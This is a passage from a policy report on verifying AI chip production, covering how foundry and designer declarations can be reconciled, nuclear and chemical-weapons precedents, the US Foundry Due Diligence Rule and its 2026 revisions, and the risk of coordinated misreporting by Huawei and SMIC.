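where *D* is the number of defects per unit of area and *n* depends on how many critical steps the process has. With *n* set to 1 for simplicity, a process that yields 70 percent for an 800 mm² die should yield about 82 percent for a 400 mm² die. If the larger die really yielded 65 percent, the smaller one should yield about 79 percent. A foundry that lied about only one product would therefore report yields that don't fit together. This is only a hint, since some designs tolerate more faults than others, but a foundry that wanted to avoid it would have to falsify other customers' figures as well.

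### Why honest figures disagree

Production time causes the largest differences. Epoch AI assumes that a foundry finishes the processor wafers about ten weeks before the designer sells the accelerator, with a range of eight to 14 weeks. If the foundry in the example finishes its 10,000 wafers at an even pace over a 13-week quarter, only the wafers from the first three weeks will be in accelerators sold by the quarter's end.

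The order is enough for 227,500 accelerators, ignoring packaging losses. The designer would have sold 52,500 of them, and the other 175,000 would still be in packaging, testing or transit. Comparing the quarter's wafers with the quarter's sales would show a gap almost 11 times as large as the 16,250 accelerators that are really missing. If production were steady, chips left over from the previous quarter would fill the gap, but production of AI chips is growing quickly. It would be better to follow each order until the designer has accounted for all of it, and to ask both companies which lots were in transit on the reporting date.

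Chips can also spend months in storage, so a designer may sell more or fewer chips in a year than it makes. Epoch AI guesses that Nvidia had finished more than a third of its end-of-2025 stock of H200s by the middle of that year. Cambricon, a Chinese chip designer, made 127,673 units in 2025 and sold 117,436, according to Epoch AI's reading of its annual report. The growth rates in the same report imply that it made about 25,000 units in 2024 and sold about 39,000. If these figures all cover the same products, Cambricon sold about 14,000 more units than it made in 2024 and about 10,000 fewer in 2025. An office without Cambricon's stock figures might have suspected a hidden factory in 2024 and missing chips in 2025.

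Partly defective dies are harder to account for. Designers put more computing circuits on a large die than they intend to use, so they can switch off faulty ones and still sell the die. Nvidia's H100 die, for example, has 144 blocks of computing circuits, and no version uses more than 132. Dies with more faults can go into cheaper products.

Suppose 65 percent of the dies in the example are good enough for the best accelerator and another 5 percent only for a cheaper one. If the foundry counts only the best dies as working and the designer counts both kinds, their figures will differ by 32,500, the same gap as in the fraud. The office could distinguish this case from fraud by looking for the cheaper products in the designer's sales and stock, so the declarations should list dies by grade.

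The contract can make the two companies' figures differ even more. If the designer buys wafers, the foundry records shipping 650,000 dies, including the bad ones, while the designer may report only the 455,000 that work. If the designer buys tested dies, both companies report 455,000. Each company therefore has to specify whether its declaration covers all the dies or only those that passed a test.

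The next losses occur in packaging. Epoch AI estimates that the more established version of TSMC's CoWoS packaging has a yield of 95 to 99 percent, and each failure ruins the processor dies attached to the package. For 227,500 accelerators, the loss would be between 2,275 and 11,375. That range of 9,100 is more than half the number of accelerators hidden in the example, so the packaging plant should report its failures so that the office doesn't have to assume a rate.

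After making these adjustments, the office can use the location of any remaining gap to help identify its cause. The 10,000 wafers make up 400 lots of 25. If the foundry has understated its yield across the whole order, every lot will differ by about 81 dies. If some shipments are late, about 29 lots will be missing and the rest will match. If someone has confused dies with two-die packages, the entry will be wrong by a factor of two. The office could check for causes like these without an inspection, and inspect only when neither company can explain the gap.

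### Two systems that compare both sides

Nuclear inspectors already compare what a sender says it sent with what a receiver says it received. They divide nuclear sites into material balance areas, zones where operators record everything that enters or leaves. When a batch moves between two areas, the sender records a quantity and the receiver measures the batch again. The European Nuclear Society's *Shipper/receiver difference* defines the term as the difference between the two figures.

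The comparison is useful only if the designer, or the packaging plant acting for it, counts the dies when they arrive. If the designer copies the number from the foundry's packing list, the shipper-receiver difference will always be zero and the office will learn nothing. Counting dies should be easier than measuring nuclear material. Instruments always have some error when they measure uranium or plutonium, but dies are separate objects, so two companies that count the same dies carefully should get the same number.

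The Chemical Weapons Convention shows what can go wrong when the two sides count different things. Each member state declares how much of certain chemicals it exported to and imported from every other member during the year. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the treaty, then compares the exporter's figure with the importer's.

Exporting and importing countries' declarations of the same chemical transfers usually disagree. According to the OPCW (2025), members declared 1,613 transfers of Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemicals, which have legitimate industrial uses, for 2023. Of the 807 transfers large enough to compare, 567 (70 percent) showed discrepancies, involving 89 countries. The Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022) gives almost the same result for 2019, when 581 of 817 transfers (71 percent)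 had discrepancies.

Many discrepancies have mundane causes. The OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* (2022) calls drafting errors one of the most frequent. Officials confuse kilograms with tonnes, or read "1,500 tonnes" as one and a half tonnes because their country uses a comma as the decimal point. A shipment that leaves in December and arrives in January appears in different years in the two countries' declarations. One country may report a mixture under the mixture's own registry number while the other reports the two ingredients separately, which turns a single delivery into three discrepancies.

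Reporting thresholds can also make two declarations disagree. If a country asks only companies with large shipments to report, its total will leave out the small ones. In one of the OPCW's examples, this is why an exporter declares 1.2 tonnes of a chemical and the importer declares 2.6 tonnes. An agreement on chips could have the same problem if it exempted small orders, since a buyer could split a large order into many exempt ones.

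The published figures don't show how many of the 567 discrepancies had innocent causes. OPCW inspectors visited 200 industrial sites in 2024 and recorded no "uncertainties", but they recommended adding information to declarations after 108 of those inspections. This suggests poor paperwork is common even where inspectors find nothing seriously wrong. The inspections don't prove the discrepancies were harmless, because the inspectors weren't sent to investigate them.

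The same OPCW report gives more encouraging results for Schedule 1, which covers the most dangerous chemicals. Members have to notify the OPCW of each Schedule 1 transfer in advance instead of only adding up the year's trade. For 28 of the 29 transfers in 2023, both countries had notified and declared the transfer. That is a small number of transfers, and it is easier to agree that a transfer happened than to agree on its size. Still, AI chip orders would be more like these transfers than like the annual totals if each order had its own number, and they would involve a few large companies instead of thousands of chemical firms.

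The OPCW's way of settling discrepancies is less suitable for chips. It writes to the countries involved, which choose a cause from a list and, for some causes, enter a corrected quantity. By doing so they agree that the OPCW can amend their declarations. If chip companies could do the same, a designer could remove a discrepancy by changing its figure to match the foundry's. An office should keep the original figure and ask for evidence of the correction, such as a packing list or test log.

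### How large a gap to ignore

An office can't investigate every difference, so it needs a tolerance, the largest difference it will accept without asking questions. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the OPCW counts a difference as a discrepancy only if it exceeds a fixed quantity. The limit is 30 tonnes for a Schedule 3 chemical but only 1 kilogram for the most tightly controlled chemical in Schedule 2. Nuclear inspectors also start with the amount that would matter, which for plutonium is 8 kilograms, roughly enough for a bomb.

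A fixed limit can leave a large gap unexplained. In another of the OPCW's examples, one country declares exporting 55 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical and the other declares importing 20. The exporter finds that it misidentified 20 tonnes and corrects its figure to 35. The remaining gap of 15 tonnes is below the limit, so the OPCW stops treating it as a discrepancy, even though nobody has explained it.

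The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let people keep 16 H100s outside monitored sites, but that number is too small to serve as the allowed gap between the designer's and the factory's figures. A wafer with 45 working dies is enough for 22 two-die accelerators, so a single wafer broken in packaging would exceed the limit. A percentage would be more practical, but it would let the largest companies hide the most accelerators. One percent of the order in the example is 2,275 accelerators, and for a designer ten times as large it would be 22,750.

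It would be better to set a separate tolerance for each item the office compares. Companies can count wafers exactly, and finished accelerators usually have serial numbers, so the tolerance for both should be zero after allowing for goods in transit. Dies can break during sawing and handling, so they need a small allowance, perhaps half a percent, or 2,275 dies in the example. The false yield would create a gap 14 times that size.

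If the office has no count of the dies and has to judge the reported yield itself, it needs statistics. Suppose that yields vary from lot to lot with a standard deviation of five percentage points. If the lots vary independently, the average over 400 lots has a standard error of

5/√400 = 0.25 percentage points.

The office might investigate any average more than three standard errors, or 0.75 points, from the expected yield. Chance alone would cause a false alarm in about one in 370 comparisons of honest figures. A limit of two standard errors would raise that rate to about one in 22, so an office that checked 400 orders a year would have about 18 false alarms instead of one.

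The false yield of 65 percent is 20 standard errors below the true one, but this test can detect it only if the office already knows that the yield should be 70 percent. For a new chip, the people who know that work for the foundry and the designer. Lots also don't vary independently, since a faulty machine can spoil many of them, and yields tend to rise as engineers gain experience with a process. The main benefit of the designer's count is that the office can compare two counts of the same dies instead of guessing what the yield should have been.

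A company can stay just below any limit it learns, so the office should also keep a running total of the differences between each pair of companies' figures. Honest mistakes will tend to cancel out over time, but a foundry that hides 0.4 percent of its dies every quarter will always be wrong in the same direction.

### Could outside estimates do the same job?

Analysts already estimate AI chip production without access to companies' order books. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei and Cambricon. For Nvidia, Epoch AI takes the company's revenue from AI computing, divides it among the different products, and then divides each amount by an estimated price. For three products, it's possible to compare Epoch AI's estimate with a total from the company:

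| Product | Epoch AI's estimate | Company's figure | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia Hopper, to October 2025, outside China | 4.3 million | 4 million | About 8 percent too high |
| Nvidia Blackwell, to October 2025, outside China | 2.54 million | 3 million | About 15 percent too low |
| Amazon Trainium2, to about the end of 2025 | 2.5 million (first estimate) | 1.4 million | About 79 percent too high |

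The company figures are rounded, so the errors are approximate. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced 6 million Blackwells, but he was counting dies. Each Blackwell has two, so the number of chips was 3 million. Epoch AI based its first Trainium2 estimate partly on satellite images of Amazon's data centres and adopted Amazon's figure after the company published it.

Estimates are less certain for companies that publish less. Epoch AI estimates that 441,000 of Google's TPUs shipped in the first quarter of 2026, with a 90 percent interval of 261,000 to 628,000. If Google had shipped 441,000 and declared only 341,000, its declaration would still be well within that range. Estimates of how many Ascend chips Huawei produced in 2025 range from 200,000 (US Commerce Department) to 805,000 (SemiAnalysis). Some of that difference may come from what was counted, since Epoch AI suspects that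 the lower figure covers only chips made entirely in China.

Wafer estimates are closer together, but the differences still amount to a lot of chips. Epoch AI's figures for TSMC's 3-nanometre shipments in 2025 are between 4 and 13 percent higher than SemiAnalysis's, depending on the quarter. Over the year that comes to 93,000 wafers, more than nine times the order in the example. In addition, most of TSMC's advanced wafers are for phones and other products. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest American designers of AI accelerators used only about 10 percent of TSMC's advanced capacity in 2025, so someone looking at the total could easily miss a few thousand extra AI wafers.

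These estimates are also not fully independent, because Epoch AI's Nvidia model starts with revenue that Nvidia reports and its TPU model relies on what Broadcom tells investors. If either company sold chips off the books, its reported revenue would omit those sales and the estimate would omit the chips.

A large hidden buyer would be easier to notice in memory and packaging than among 3-nanometre wafers, because AI accelerators use most of the supply of both. By Epoch AI's estimate, the same four designers bought about 90 percent of the world's high-bandwidth memory in 2025 and used about 87 percent of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity. In the last quarter of 2024, the share of memory that Epoch AI couldn't attribute to the four designers rose to about 38 percent, which Epoch AI considers consistent with reports that Chinese companies were stockpiling it before US export controls took effect.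 But the unattributed share had been roughly a third for most of that year, and the increase of a few percentage points could also be a modelling error.

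## The US rule that collects designers' data through foundries

The United States already collects some of the figures that outside analysts have to estimate. Under the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, a foundry that makes advanced chips for certain designers must vet those designers and tell the government how many chips it sold to each. The rule is meant to keep AI chips out of China rather than to count them, but it is the closest US rule to a designer's declaration. It also shows how much a government can learn about designers from the factories.

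### How a foundry shows that a chip is not an AI chip

Foundries often can't judge a chip's performance for themselves, so the Bureau of Industry and Security reversed the burden of proof. A foundry or packaging company that wants to export a logic chip must presume that it is a controlled AI chip for data centres if it is made at the 16/14-nanometre node or below, or if it has non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind found in nearly all advanced processors. The presumption therefore covers phone processors and networking chips as well as accelerators. It binds only foundries and packaging companies, so a distributor that resells a finished chip can rely on the chip's actual specifications.

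A chip is in the controlled category if its total processing performance (TPP) is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density (TPP divided by die area in square millimetres) is at least 5.92. For example, a chip with a TPP of 2,000 is in the category if its die is 300 mm², which gives a density of 6.7, but not if its die is 400 mm², which gives a density of 5.

Under the text of January 2025, a foundry or packaging company can overcome the presumption in three ways:

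- An approved or authorized designer provides a datasheet or other statement showing that the chip's TPP and performance density are below the limits.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo (which include China), and attests that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- An approved packaging company packages the chip and attests to the same thing.

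The transistor limit for packages without high-bandwidth memory rises to 35 billion for exports completed in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029. The January 2025 text includes no figure for 2028.

The foundry estimates a package's transistor count by multiplying the area of each advanced logic die by the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimetre, then adding the results. If a process fits 130 million transistors into a square millimetre, a 200 mm² die counts as 26 billion, which is under the limit, but a package with two of them counts as 52 billion, which is over it. Because the dies are added together, a customer can't avoid the limit by ordering small dies and having another company combine them. The method can greatly overstate the true number, because real chips aren't packed that tightly everywhere. In a close case, the foundry can estimate the number from the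 layout file instead.

A manufacturer can check the facts that the transistor routes rely on, but it has to trust the designer's statement. The Bureau expected most orders to use the designer's statement, because designers in the eligible countries provide the vast majority of foundries' revenue.

None of this frees a chip that really is an AI accelerator. For those, the foundry relies on a licence exception, which is a standing permission to export without applying each time. One of them, Advanced Compute Manufacturing, lets companies send controlled chips to private firms for development, production or storage, provided the firms aren't in Macau or an arms-embargoed country and don't have their headquarters or ultimate parent there. The rule restricted this exception to chips from approved and authorized designers. The designer's status therefore affects both ordinary chips and AI chips:

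| Order | How the foundry can export it (January 2025 text) | Quantity in the quarterly report? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia accelerator | Licence exception, because Nvidia is an approved designer | No |
| MediaTek phone processor | MediaTek states that it is below the limits | No |
| Accelerator from an authorized Taiwanese start-up | Licence exception | Yes |
| Chip with 20 billion transistors from a designer with neither status, packaged by Amkor | Amkor attests to the transistor count | No |
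| Bare AI dies from a Chinese designer | Only with a licence | No |

### Approved designers and authorized designers

To become an approved designer, a company sends the Bureau a description of its ownership, the advanced chips it expects to design, their performance and their intended uses, and agrees to let US officials inspect its premises. An interagency committee then considers its export-control record, its relationships with other companies and how well it can prevent diversion. Once approved, the company must report any important change, and the government can suspend or revoke its status. An approved designer therefore makes a kind of declaration, but it covers planned products and contains no order quantities.

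The first list of approved designers, from January 2025, includes Nvidia, AMD, Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Broadcom, Marvell and MediaTek. Alchip and Global Unichip are not on that list.

A designer that has not gone through the review can qualify as an authorized designer if it has its headquarters in Taiwan or in one of two groups of countries made up mostly of US allies. It must not be located in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, or be controlled by a parent company from one of those places. It must also agree to give the foundry the information for the quarterly report. Alchip and Global Unichip are Taiwanese, so they could qualify.

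The Bureau of Industry and Security meant authorized status to be temporary. From April 13, 2026, a designer would also need to have applied for approval to hold that status, and would lose it 180 days after applying. Six days before that date, the Bureau's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the cut-off to December 31, 2026, to give companies more time to apply and the Bureau more time to process applications. The Bureau estimated that the extension would add 20 approved designers.

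The 180 days start when a company applies rather than at the cut-off, which gives companies a reason to apply late. A company that applied on November 1, 2026 would lose its authorized status on April 30, 2027, while one that applied on December 31 would keep it until June 29. If the review took longer than 180 days, the foundry could no longer rely on the company's status and might need a licence to ship the company's chips.

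The rule adds definitions of "front-end fabricator" and of a packaging and test company but not of "designer", so it is hard to apply to chips that intermediaries order. If TSMC treats Amazon as the designer of Trainium3, the chip comes from an approved company and TSMC has nothing to report. If it treats Alchip as the designer, and Alchip has only authorized status, TSMC would have to report Alchip's share to the government, an estimated 1.26 million chips in 2026.

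### What the government receives every quarter

For each authorized designer, the foundry sends the Bureau of Industry and Security the company's name, address and contact person, and a completed vetting form. It also lists the AI chips it sold to the company during the quarter, with the designer, product names, model number if known, and quantity. The reporting periods end on the last day of January, April, July and October, and the foundry has about a month to file, so the government might not learn of a February 1 sale until the end of May.

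The vetting form has 21 yes-or-no questions, and "yes" is always the worrying answer. Some are basic, asking whether the company lacks a website, has an invalid address, or has a phone number with another country's code. Others ask whether its senior managers overlap with those of a company on a US screening list, whether anyone in its corporate hierarchy is Chinese, and whether a third party in another country is paying. The foundry must investigate any "yes" before going ahead, and must write down how it resolved the problem.

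Sophgo would not have reached the form, because its headquarters were in China and it therefore could not have been an authorized designer. TSMC would have needed a licence to send it bare AI dies, whatever Sophgo claimed about them. A more careful front company would register in an allied country and hide its Chinese owner, and questions about websites and phone numbers are unlikely to expose a competent one. The most useful question in that case is whether the quantity is inconsistent with the company's size, because a front for a company like Huawei has to order far more chips than the front's own business could plausibly sell.

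The form relies on the foundry to ask hard questions about its own customer, even though the foundry profits from the order. But the foundry must put its answers in writing, which makes it harder to claim later that it noticed nothing.

The rule is less clear about chips that an authorized designer has declared to be below the limits. The general duty to report covers chips that the foundry must presume to be AI chips, as well as those that really are. But the line for quantity mentions only chips "classified" as AI chips. If that line is read literally, a false datasheet could take a chip out of the category and so keep its quantity out of the report. The Bureau's explanation of the rule suggests that it wanted the quantities of presumed chips too, so the gap may be a drafting mistake.

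### Why Nvidia's chips are not in the count

The foundry doesn't have to report sales to approved designers. The government therefore gets quarterly quantities for newcomers but not for Nvidia, AMD, Google or Amazon. Those four buy most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, so the reports probably omit most of the world's AI chip production.

This makes sense for export control, because the Bureau has already vetted Nvidia and knows much less about a start-up. An agreement that limited production would mainly need data from the largest designers, because their errors would affect the total most. A 10 percent error by a start-up with 5,000 accelerators would make the total wrong by 500, while the same error by a company that made 5 million would make it wrong by 500,000.

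Coverage also shrinks as designers win approval. If an authorized designer sells 20,000 accelerators in one quarter, then wins approval and sells 200,000 in the next, the foundry's reports include only the first figure. If the Bureau's estimate of 20 more approved designers is right, the extension will remove up to 20 companies from the reports. A company that first applies after the cut-off would be authorized for only 180 days, which can overlap with at most three reporting periods.

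The Bureau could fill this gap fairly easily. It has warned that it may impose reporting requirements on any approved designer that raises security concerns. Extending the reports to all 33 companies on the first list would mean no more than 132 company reports a year from each foundry, which already has the sales figures. The Bureau expected the rule's changes to the licence exceptions to generate 1,704 submissions taking 385 hours in total, or less than 14 minutes each. That seems optimistic for a form with 21 questions, but even at ten hours per report, 132 reports would take 1,320 hours, less than one full-time employee works in a year.

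Such a report would still be a manufacturer's declaration. The designer tells the foundry who it is and what its chip can do, and the foundry adds its own sales. The designer does not have to report how many chips it ordered or received. If a foundry made 100,000 chips for an authorized designer and reported 90,000, the government would have no second figure to check the report against. The rule is therefore a good precedent for making designers disclose their identity and their chips' performance, but it provides no evidence on whether a second count of the same order is useful.

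The US rule offers a practical way to get designers to cooperate. A designer that refuses to give the foundry its information can't be authorized, and its chips become harder to export. An international agreement could use the same leverage. Ideally, though, the designer would send its quantities directly to the monitoring office, so that the foundry couldn't see them and adjust its own.

### What the chip industry objected to

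The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), whose members account for more than 99 percent of US chip revenue, sent the Bureau seven comments on the due diligence provisions in March 2025. Most were about when a company must make an attestation and which chips need one. The association did not ask the Bureau in any of them to drop the quarterly reports, although the largest American designers were exempt from those reports.

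If the designer is neither approved nor authorized, the foundry can't ship the wafers to the packaging company until that company provides an attestation. The association argues that a packaging company can't accurately describe the finished product before it has received the wafers and packaged them.

The packaging company can work out the transistor count before packaging starts, using the planned number of dies, their area and the foundry's process. But it would be attesting to a plan that the customer might later change, for example by asking for four dies in each package instead of two. A better rule would require one statement about the plan before the wafers leave the foundry and another about the actual product after packaging.

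The association wanted the Bureau to drop the first statement when a foundry ships to an approved packaging company. The packaging company would still have to overcome the presumption before it exported the finished chips, which reduces the risk. But if the product turned out to be over the limit, the wafers would already be at the packaging plant. An agreement with the same exemption would give less warning of where dies were going.

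The association asked for an exemption for multi-project wafers, which are used for prototypes. It said that these runs usually produce only a few hundred dies of each design, and that each die's transistor count is fixed once the foundry has cut the wafer. The second argument is weak because the Bureau was concerned that someone might put several dies into one package, and a fixed count per die doesn't prevent that.

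The small quantities are a better reason for an exemption. As a fallback, the association proposed exempting up to 600 bare dies or ten wafers per customer on each production run. But a customer could book a place on one run after another. Over 12 runs a year, that would allow 7,200 dies, enough for 3,600 two-die accelerators. An annual limit for each customer would make the exemption much safer.

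The association also proposed exempting chips with fewer than ten billion transistors, because they are far below the limit and unlikely to be useful for training AI. Someone could still put four dies of nine billion transistors each into one package, for a total of 36 billion, which is over the limit. The association anticipated something like this and offered to restrict the exemption to chips without high-bandwidth memory or an equivalent, such as a connection for joining dies together. With that restriction, the exemption looks reasonable, because it would spare foundries a lot of paperwork on chips that nobody could easily turn into accelerators.

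Designers fill empty parts of a layout with dummy transistors, which do nothing, because an even surface is easier to manufacture. The association wanted the Bureau to exclude them and said that the rule gave no guidance. But a technical note tells foundries that work from the layout file to estimate "both active and passive" transistors, which could well include dummies. The difference matters only near the limit. A chip with 31 billion transistors, two billion of them dummies, would exceed the limit only if the dummies counted. Dummies make no difference when the foundry multiplies density by area.

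The rule doesn't specify whether approval of a packaging company covers its subsidiaries, and the association asked the Bureau to confirm that it does. SPIL, for example, belongs to ASE Technology Holding, but only ASE is on the first list. Approving every subsidiary would be convenient, but the request included plants in arms-embargoed countries, with the parent company attesting on their behalf. If US officials can't visit a plant in China, they would have to rely on a signature from its parent abroad, which is weaker evidence than an inspection.

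The association also made two sensible requests. The first was to exempt foundries' own test chips, which come back to the foundry after packaging. A foundry's records of what it sent out and got back would be enough to confirm that none had gone elsewhere. The second was to let only companies that do packaging attest to the transistor count, since a company that only tests chips can't verify it.

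### The licence requirement that disappeared

The presumption determines what kind of chip a foundry should assume it has. In January 2025, a separate regulation determined whether the foundry needed a licence to export that kind of chip. This was the AI Diffusion Rule, published one day earlier, which required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country, with various exceptions.

In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. The Foundry Due Diligence Rule remained law, but its effect became uncertain. For example, if an unvetted designer in Malaysia ordered a large die from TSMC, TSMC would still have to presume that the die was an AI chip, but without a worldwide licence requirement the presumption might have no consequence.

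Elizabeth Warren (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, made this argument in a July 2026 letter to Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau. She wrote that the administration had inadvertently removed the licence requirement that made the rule effective. Kessler had testified that a chipmaker supplying a Chinese front company would violate US controls. But a foundry can obey that prohibition only if it recognises the front company, whereas a worldwide licence requirement applies even if the foundry suspects nothing.

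The Bureau had issued guidance on AI chip exports on May 31 and June 17, but neither document dealt with foundries. Warren noticed that the second document's file name had originally included "fdd", the usual abbreviation for the foundry rule, and that someone later changed it. She asked for any drafts and for every quarterly report and vetting form that foundries had filed since May 2025, which would show whether they had kept filing.

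Moolenaar raised the same problem in his August 6 letter from the House Select Committee on China, but called it an ambiguity. As far as his committee knew, TSMC and other foundries had followed the rule throughout. He worried that they might stop, or that a company facing prosecution might use the confusion as a defence. He proposed that the Bureau either issue guidance confirming that foundries still needed licences, or formally repeal the AI Diffusion Rule and create a separate worldwide requirement for foundries and packaging companies.

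Warren and Moolenaar don't really contradict each other, since she was writing mainly about what the law required and he about what foundries were doing. Neither letter identifies a shipment that went to China because of the gap. The April extension suggests that the Bureau of Industry and Security still considered the rule in force, since it would have had little reason to extend a deadline in a rule that no longer applied. In the extension, the Bureau referred to the section containing the worldwide licence requirement but did not say it would enforce that requirement, so a foundry's lawyers could still have argued either way.

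### What changed in November 2026

The Bureau settled much of this with a new regulation that took effect on November 19, 2026. Most of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is about data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a licence is required above 12 million TPP, or about 760 Nvidia H100s. The regulation also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule and makes the foundry presumption harder to overcome.

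*Controls In The Cloud* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes a worldwide licence requirement for foundries and packaging companies that transfer certain advanced chips from a designer that is neither approved nor authorized. If that reading is right, the Bureau did roughly what Moolenaar suggested in his second proposal, and the foundry rule no longer depends on a regulation that nobody enforces. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that the Advanced Compute Manufacturing exception remains. The new regulation does not obviously settle whether foundries needed licences between May 2025 and November 2026, which could matter if the government investigates shipments from that period.

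Lawyers disagree about who has lost the transistor-count routes. Steptoe's *BIS Targets Data Center Remote Access* (2026) reads the change broadly, saying that a foundry can now overcome the presumption only if the designer is approved or authorized. The Bureau of Industry and Security's summary describes a narrower change, with fewer routes for designers in places that need a licence to receive AI chips. Morrison Foerster similarly writes that the effect depends on where the designer or its ultimate parent is.

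A designer in Singapore is worse off on any of these readings, because the Bureau introduced a new licence requirement for Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil. The position of an Israeli designer with a modest networking chip is less certain. Holland & Knight warn that Israeli designers of advanced chips can't become authorized and face immediate disruption unless they already have approval. On Steptoe's reading, that warning would cover this designer even if the chip's transistor count were far below the limit. The Bureau's summary is probably the safer guide to what it intended, but the regulation is interim and open for public comment until January 19, 2027, and the Bureau could still clarify or change it.

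The November changes have mixed effects on counting chips. More designers now have a reason to seek approval, so the government should learn more about who is designing advanced chips and what they plan to make. But a designer that wins approval drops out of the quarterly reports, and the Bureau's summary of the new regulation doesn't mention adding approved designers to them.

The government may get some figures on the largest designers' chips from another part of the regulation. Companies can send AI chips to American-owned customers in the five newly restricted countries without a licence if they report the shipments. A delivery of Nvidia accelerators to an American cloud company's data centre in Malaysia may therefore have to be reported, even though TSMC's sale of the same chips to Nvidia does not. Whoever exports or transfers the chips must file the report, and that could be a server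 maker instead of Nvidia.

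## When designers and factories would misreport together, and how secrets could be protected

Under the US rule, the foundry files the only count of each sale, so it can deceive the government without anyone's help. If the designer also had to report, the foundry would usually need the designer to repeat the lie. The benefit of the designer's report depends on how willing the designer would be to lie.

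### The chance that a lie passes

Let *p* be the probability that a factory falsifies its figure for an order, and *q* the probability that the designer then joins in with a false figure to match. The lie passes with probability

p × q.

A false report passes with probability *p* when only the factory declares, and the designer would join the lie with probability *q*. If *p* is 5 percent and *q* is 10 percent, requiring both declarations lowers the chance that the lie passes to 0.5 percent, which stops nine in ten of the lies that would have passed on the factory's report alone. If *q* is 95 percent, the chance falls only to 4.75 percent, and the second declaration stops one in 20. When one government directs both companies, *q* approaches 1 and the second declaration adds almost no protection.

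We can't reliably estimate *q* from how honest a designer is overall. A designer might falsify only 1 percent of its reports and still lie nearly every time the factory does, because the factory's reason for lying, such as a ministry's order or a shared profit, also applies to the designer.

The formula holds only if the monitoring office notices every mismatch. If the office overlooks a share *m* of them, the lie passes with probability p(q + (1 − q)m). With *p* at 5 percent, *q* at 10 percent and *m* at 20 percent, the probability is 1.4 percent, almost three times as high as before. The formula also applies only to lies about dies that the designer received, not to lies about dies that the foundry secretly sells to another buyer.

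If *q* is high, a third source can help, as long as it isn't under the same pressure. Suppose the designer would join 95 percent of the time, but a memory supplier would back up the lie only 20 percent of the time. The chance that the lie succeeds falls from 4.75 percent to 0.95 percent.

### A US designer and a Taiwanese foundry

Nvidia and TSMC have different owners, auditors and governments. Their interests in each shipment also conflict, since TSMC wants payment for every wafer and Nvidia doesn't want to pay for wafers it never received. To hide dies together, the two companies would need false invoices and the silence of staff in two countries.

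But a production limit would give them a common interest, because both would earn more by exceeding it. Scher and Thiergart also assume that the cheats to worry about are well-resourced states. China would mainly fear that the US government had asked both companies to under-report, so it would probably estimate a much higher *q* for this pair than the United States would.

Recent smuggling allegations offer little reassurance. US authorities are investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company and Nvidia customer, sent large quantities of advanced chips to Chinese companies, according to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026). Singapore is investigating Megaspeed for alleged "false declarations" about server purchases. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen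 Huang, admitted to Congress that some of its chips had ended up in China, but says in his defence that Nvidia didn't know.

These allegations concern chips Nvidia had already sold and are not evidence that Nvidia and TSMC misreported an order. If Nvidia really didn't know, its order declaration would have been accurate but would not have helped anyone find the chips. A rival government could still cite the case as a reason not to trust an American designer.

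Records the companies keep for other authorities could support their declarations. A designer that hid sales from the monitoring office would also have to hide them from its auditors and the tax authorities, or explain the difference. Prosecutors with no role in the agreement might also investigate it. California's attorney general, for example, is investigating whether Nvidia misled investors about the risk of China obtaining its chips, according to Business Today's *Nvidia faces California probe over restricted China chip flows and investor disclosures*.

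Customs data are a further check, because the exporting and importing countries each record the same shipment. But customs categories are broad and usually don't identify the chip model. China also might not trust records kept by the United States and its partners, so it would want its own inspectors in the packaging plants.

### Huawei and SMIC

SMIC makes Huawei's Ascend 950PR, and Huawei is aiming for about 750,000 in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. The Chinese government strongly influences both the companies that make these chips and those that buy them. United Daily News's *華為逆襲 AI晶片出貨拚倍增* (2026), citing a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources, reports that Beijing has encouraged chip companies to license technology to one another and that Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang warned large AI companies that anyone who refused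 to use Chinese chips was a traitor.

A government that can coordinate producers and customers this closely could also coordinate their declarations. Pressing companies to buy domestic chips is not the same as ordering them to falsify records, but an outsider should still assume that *q* is close to 1. Reports from Alibaba or Tencent, which have ordered Ascend chips, would have much the same weakness.

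Huawei and the factories that make its chips may not be separate companies. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei is adding two dedicated chip plants whose ownership is unclear. DIGITIMES named several companies in Qingdao, Dongguan and Shenzhen that Huawei reportedly works through, most of them state-owned or backed by local governments. TechRadar's *Leaving Apple, Intel, and Nvidia in the dust?* describes an alleged network of 11 plants, which Huawei denies. If these reports are right, Huawei would in effect write some of the foundries' declarations as well as its own.

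Memory suppliers' records would be a partial substitute for an independent foundry. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend units in 2026, based largely on how much memory it can get:

| Chip | Estimated units in 2026 | Likely source of memory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Lower-bandwidth memory, possibly from the Chinese maker CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled Samsung memory and memory smuggled in 2025 |
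| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | High-bandwidth memory from CXMT and XMC, another Chinese maker |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

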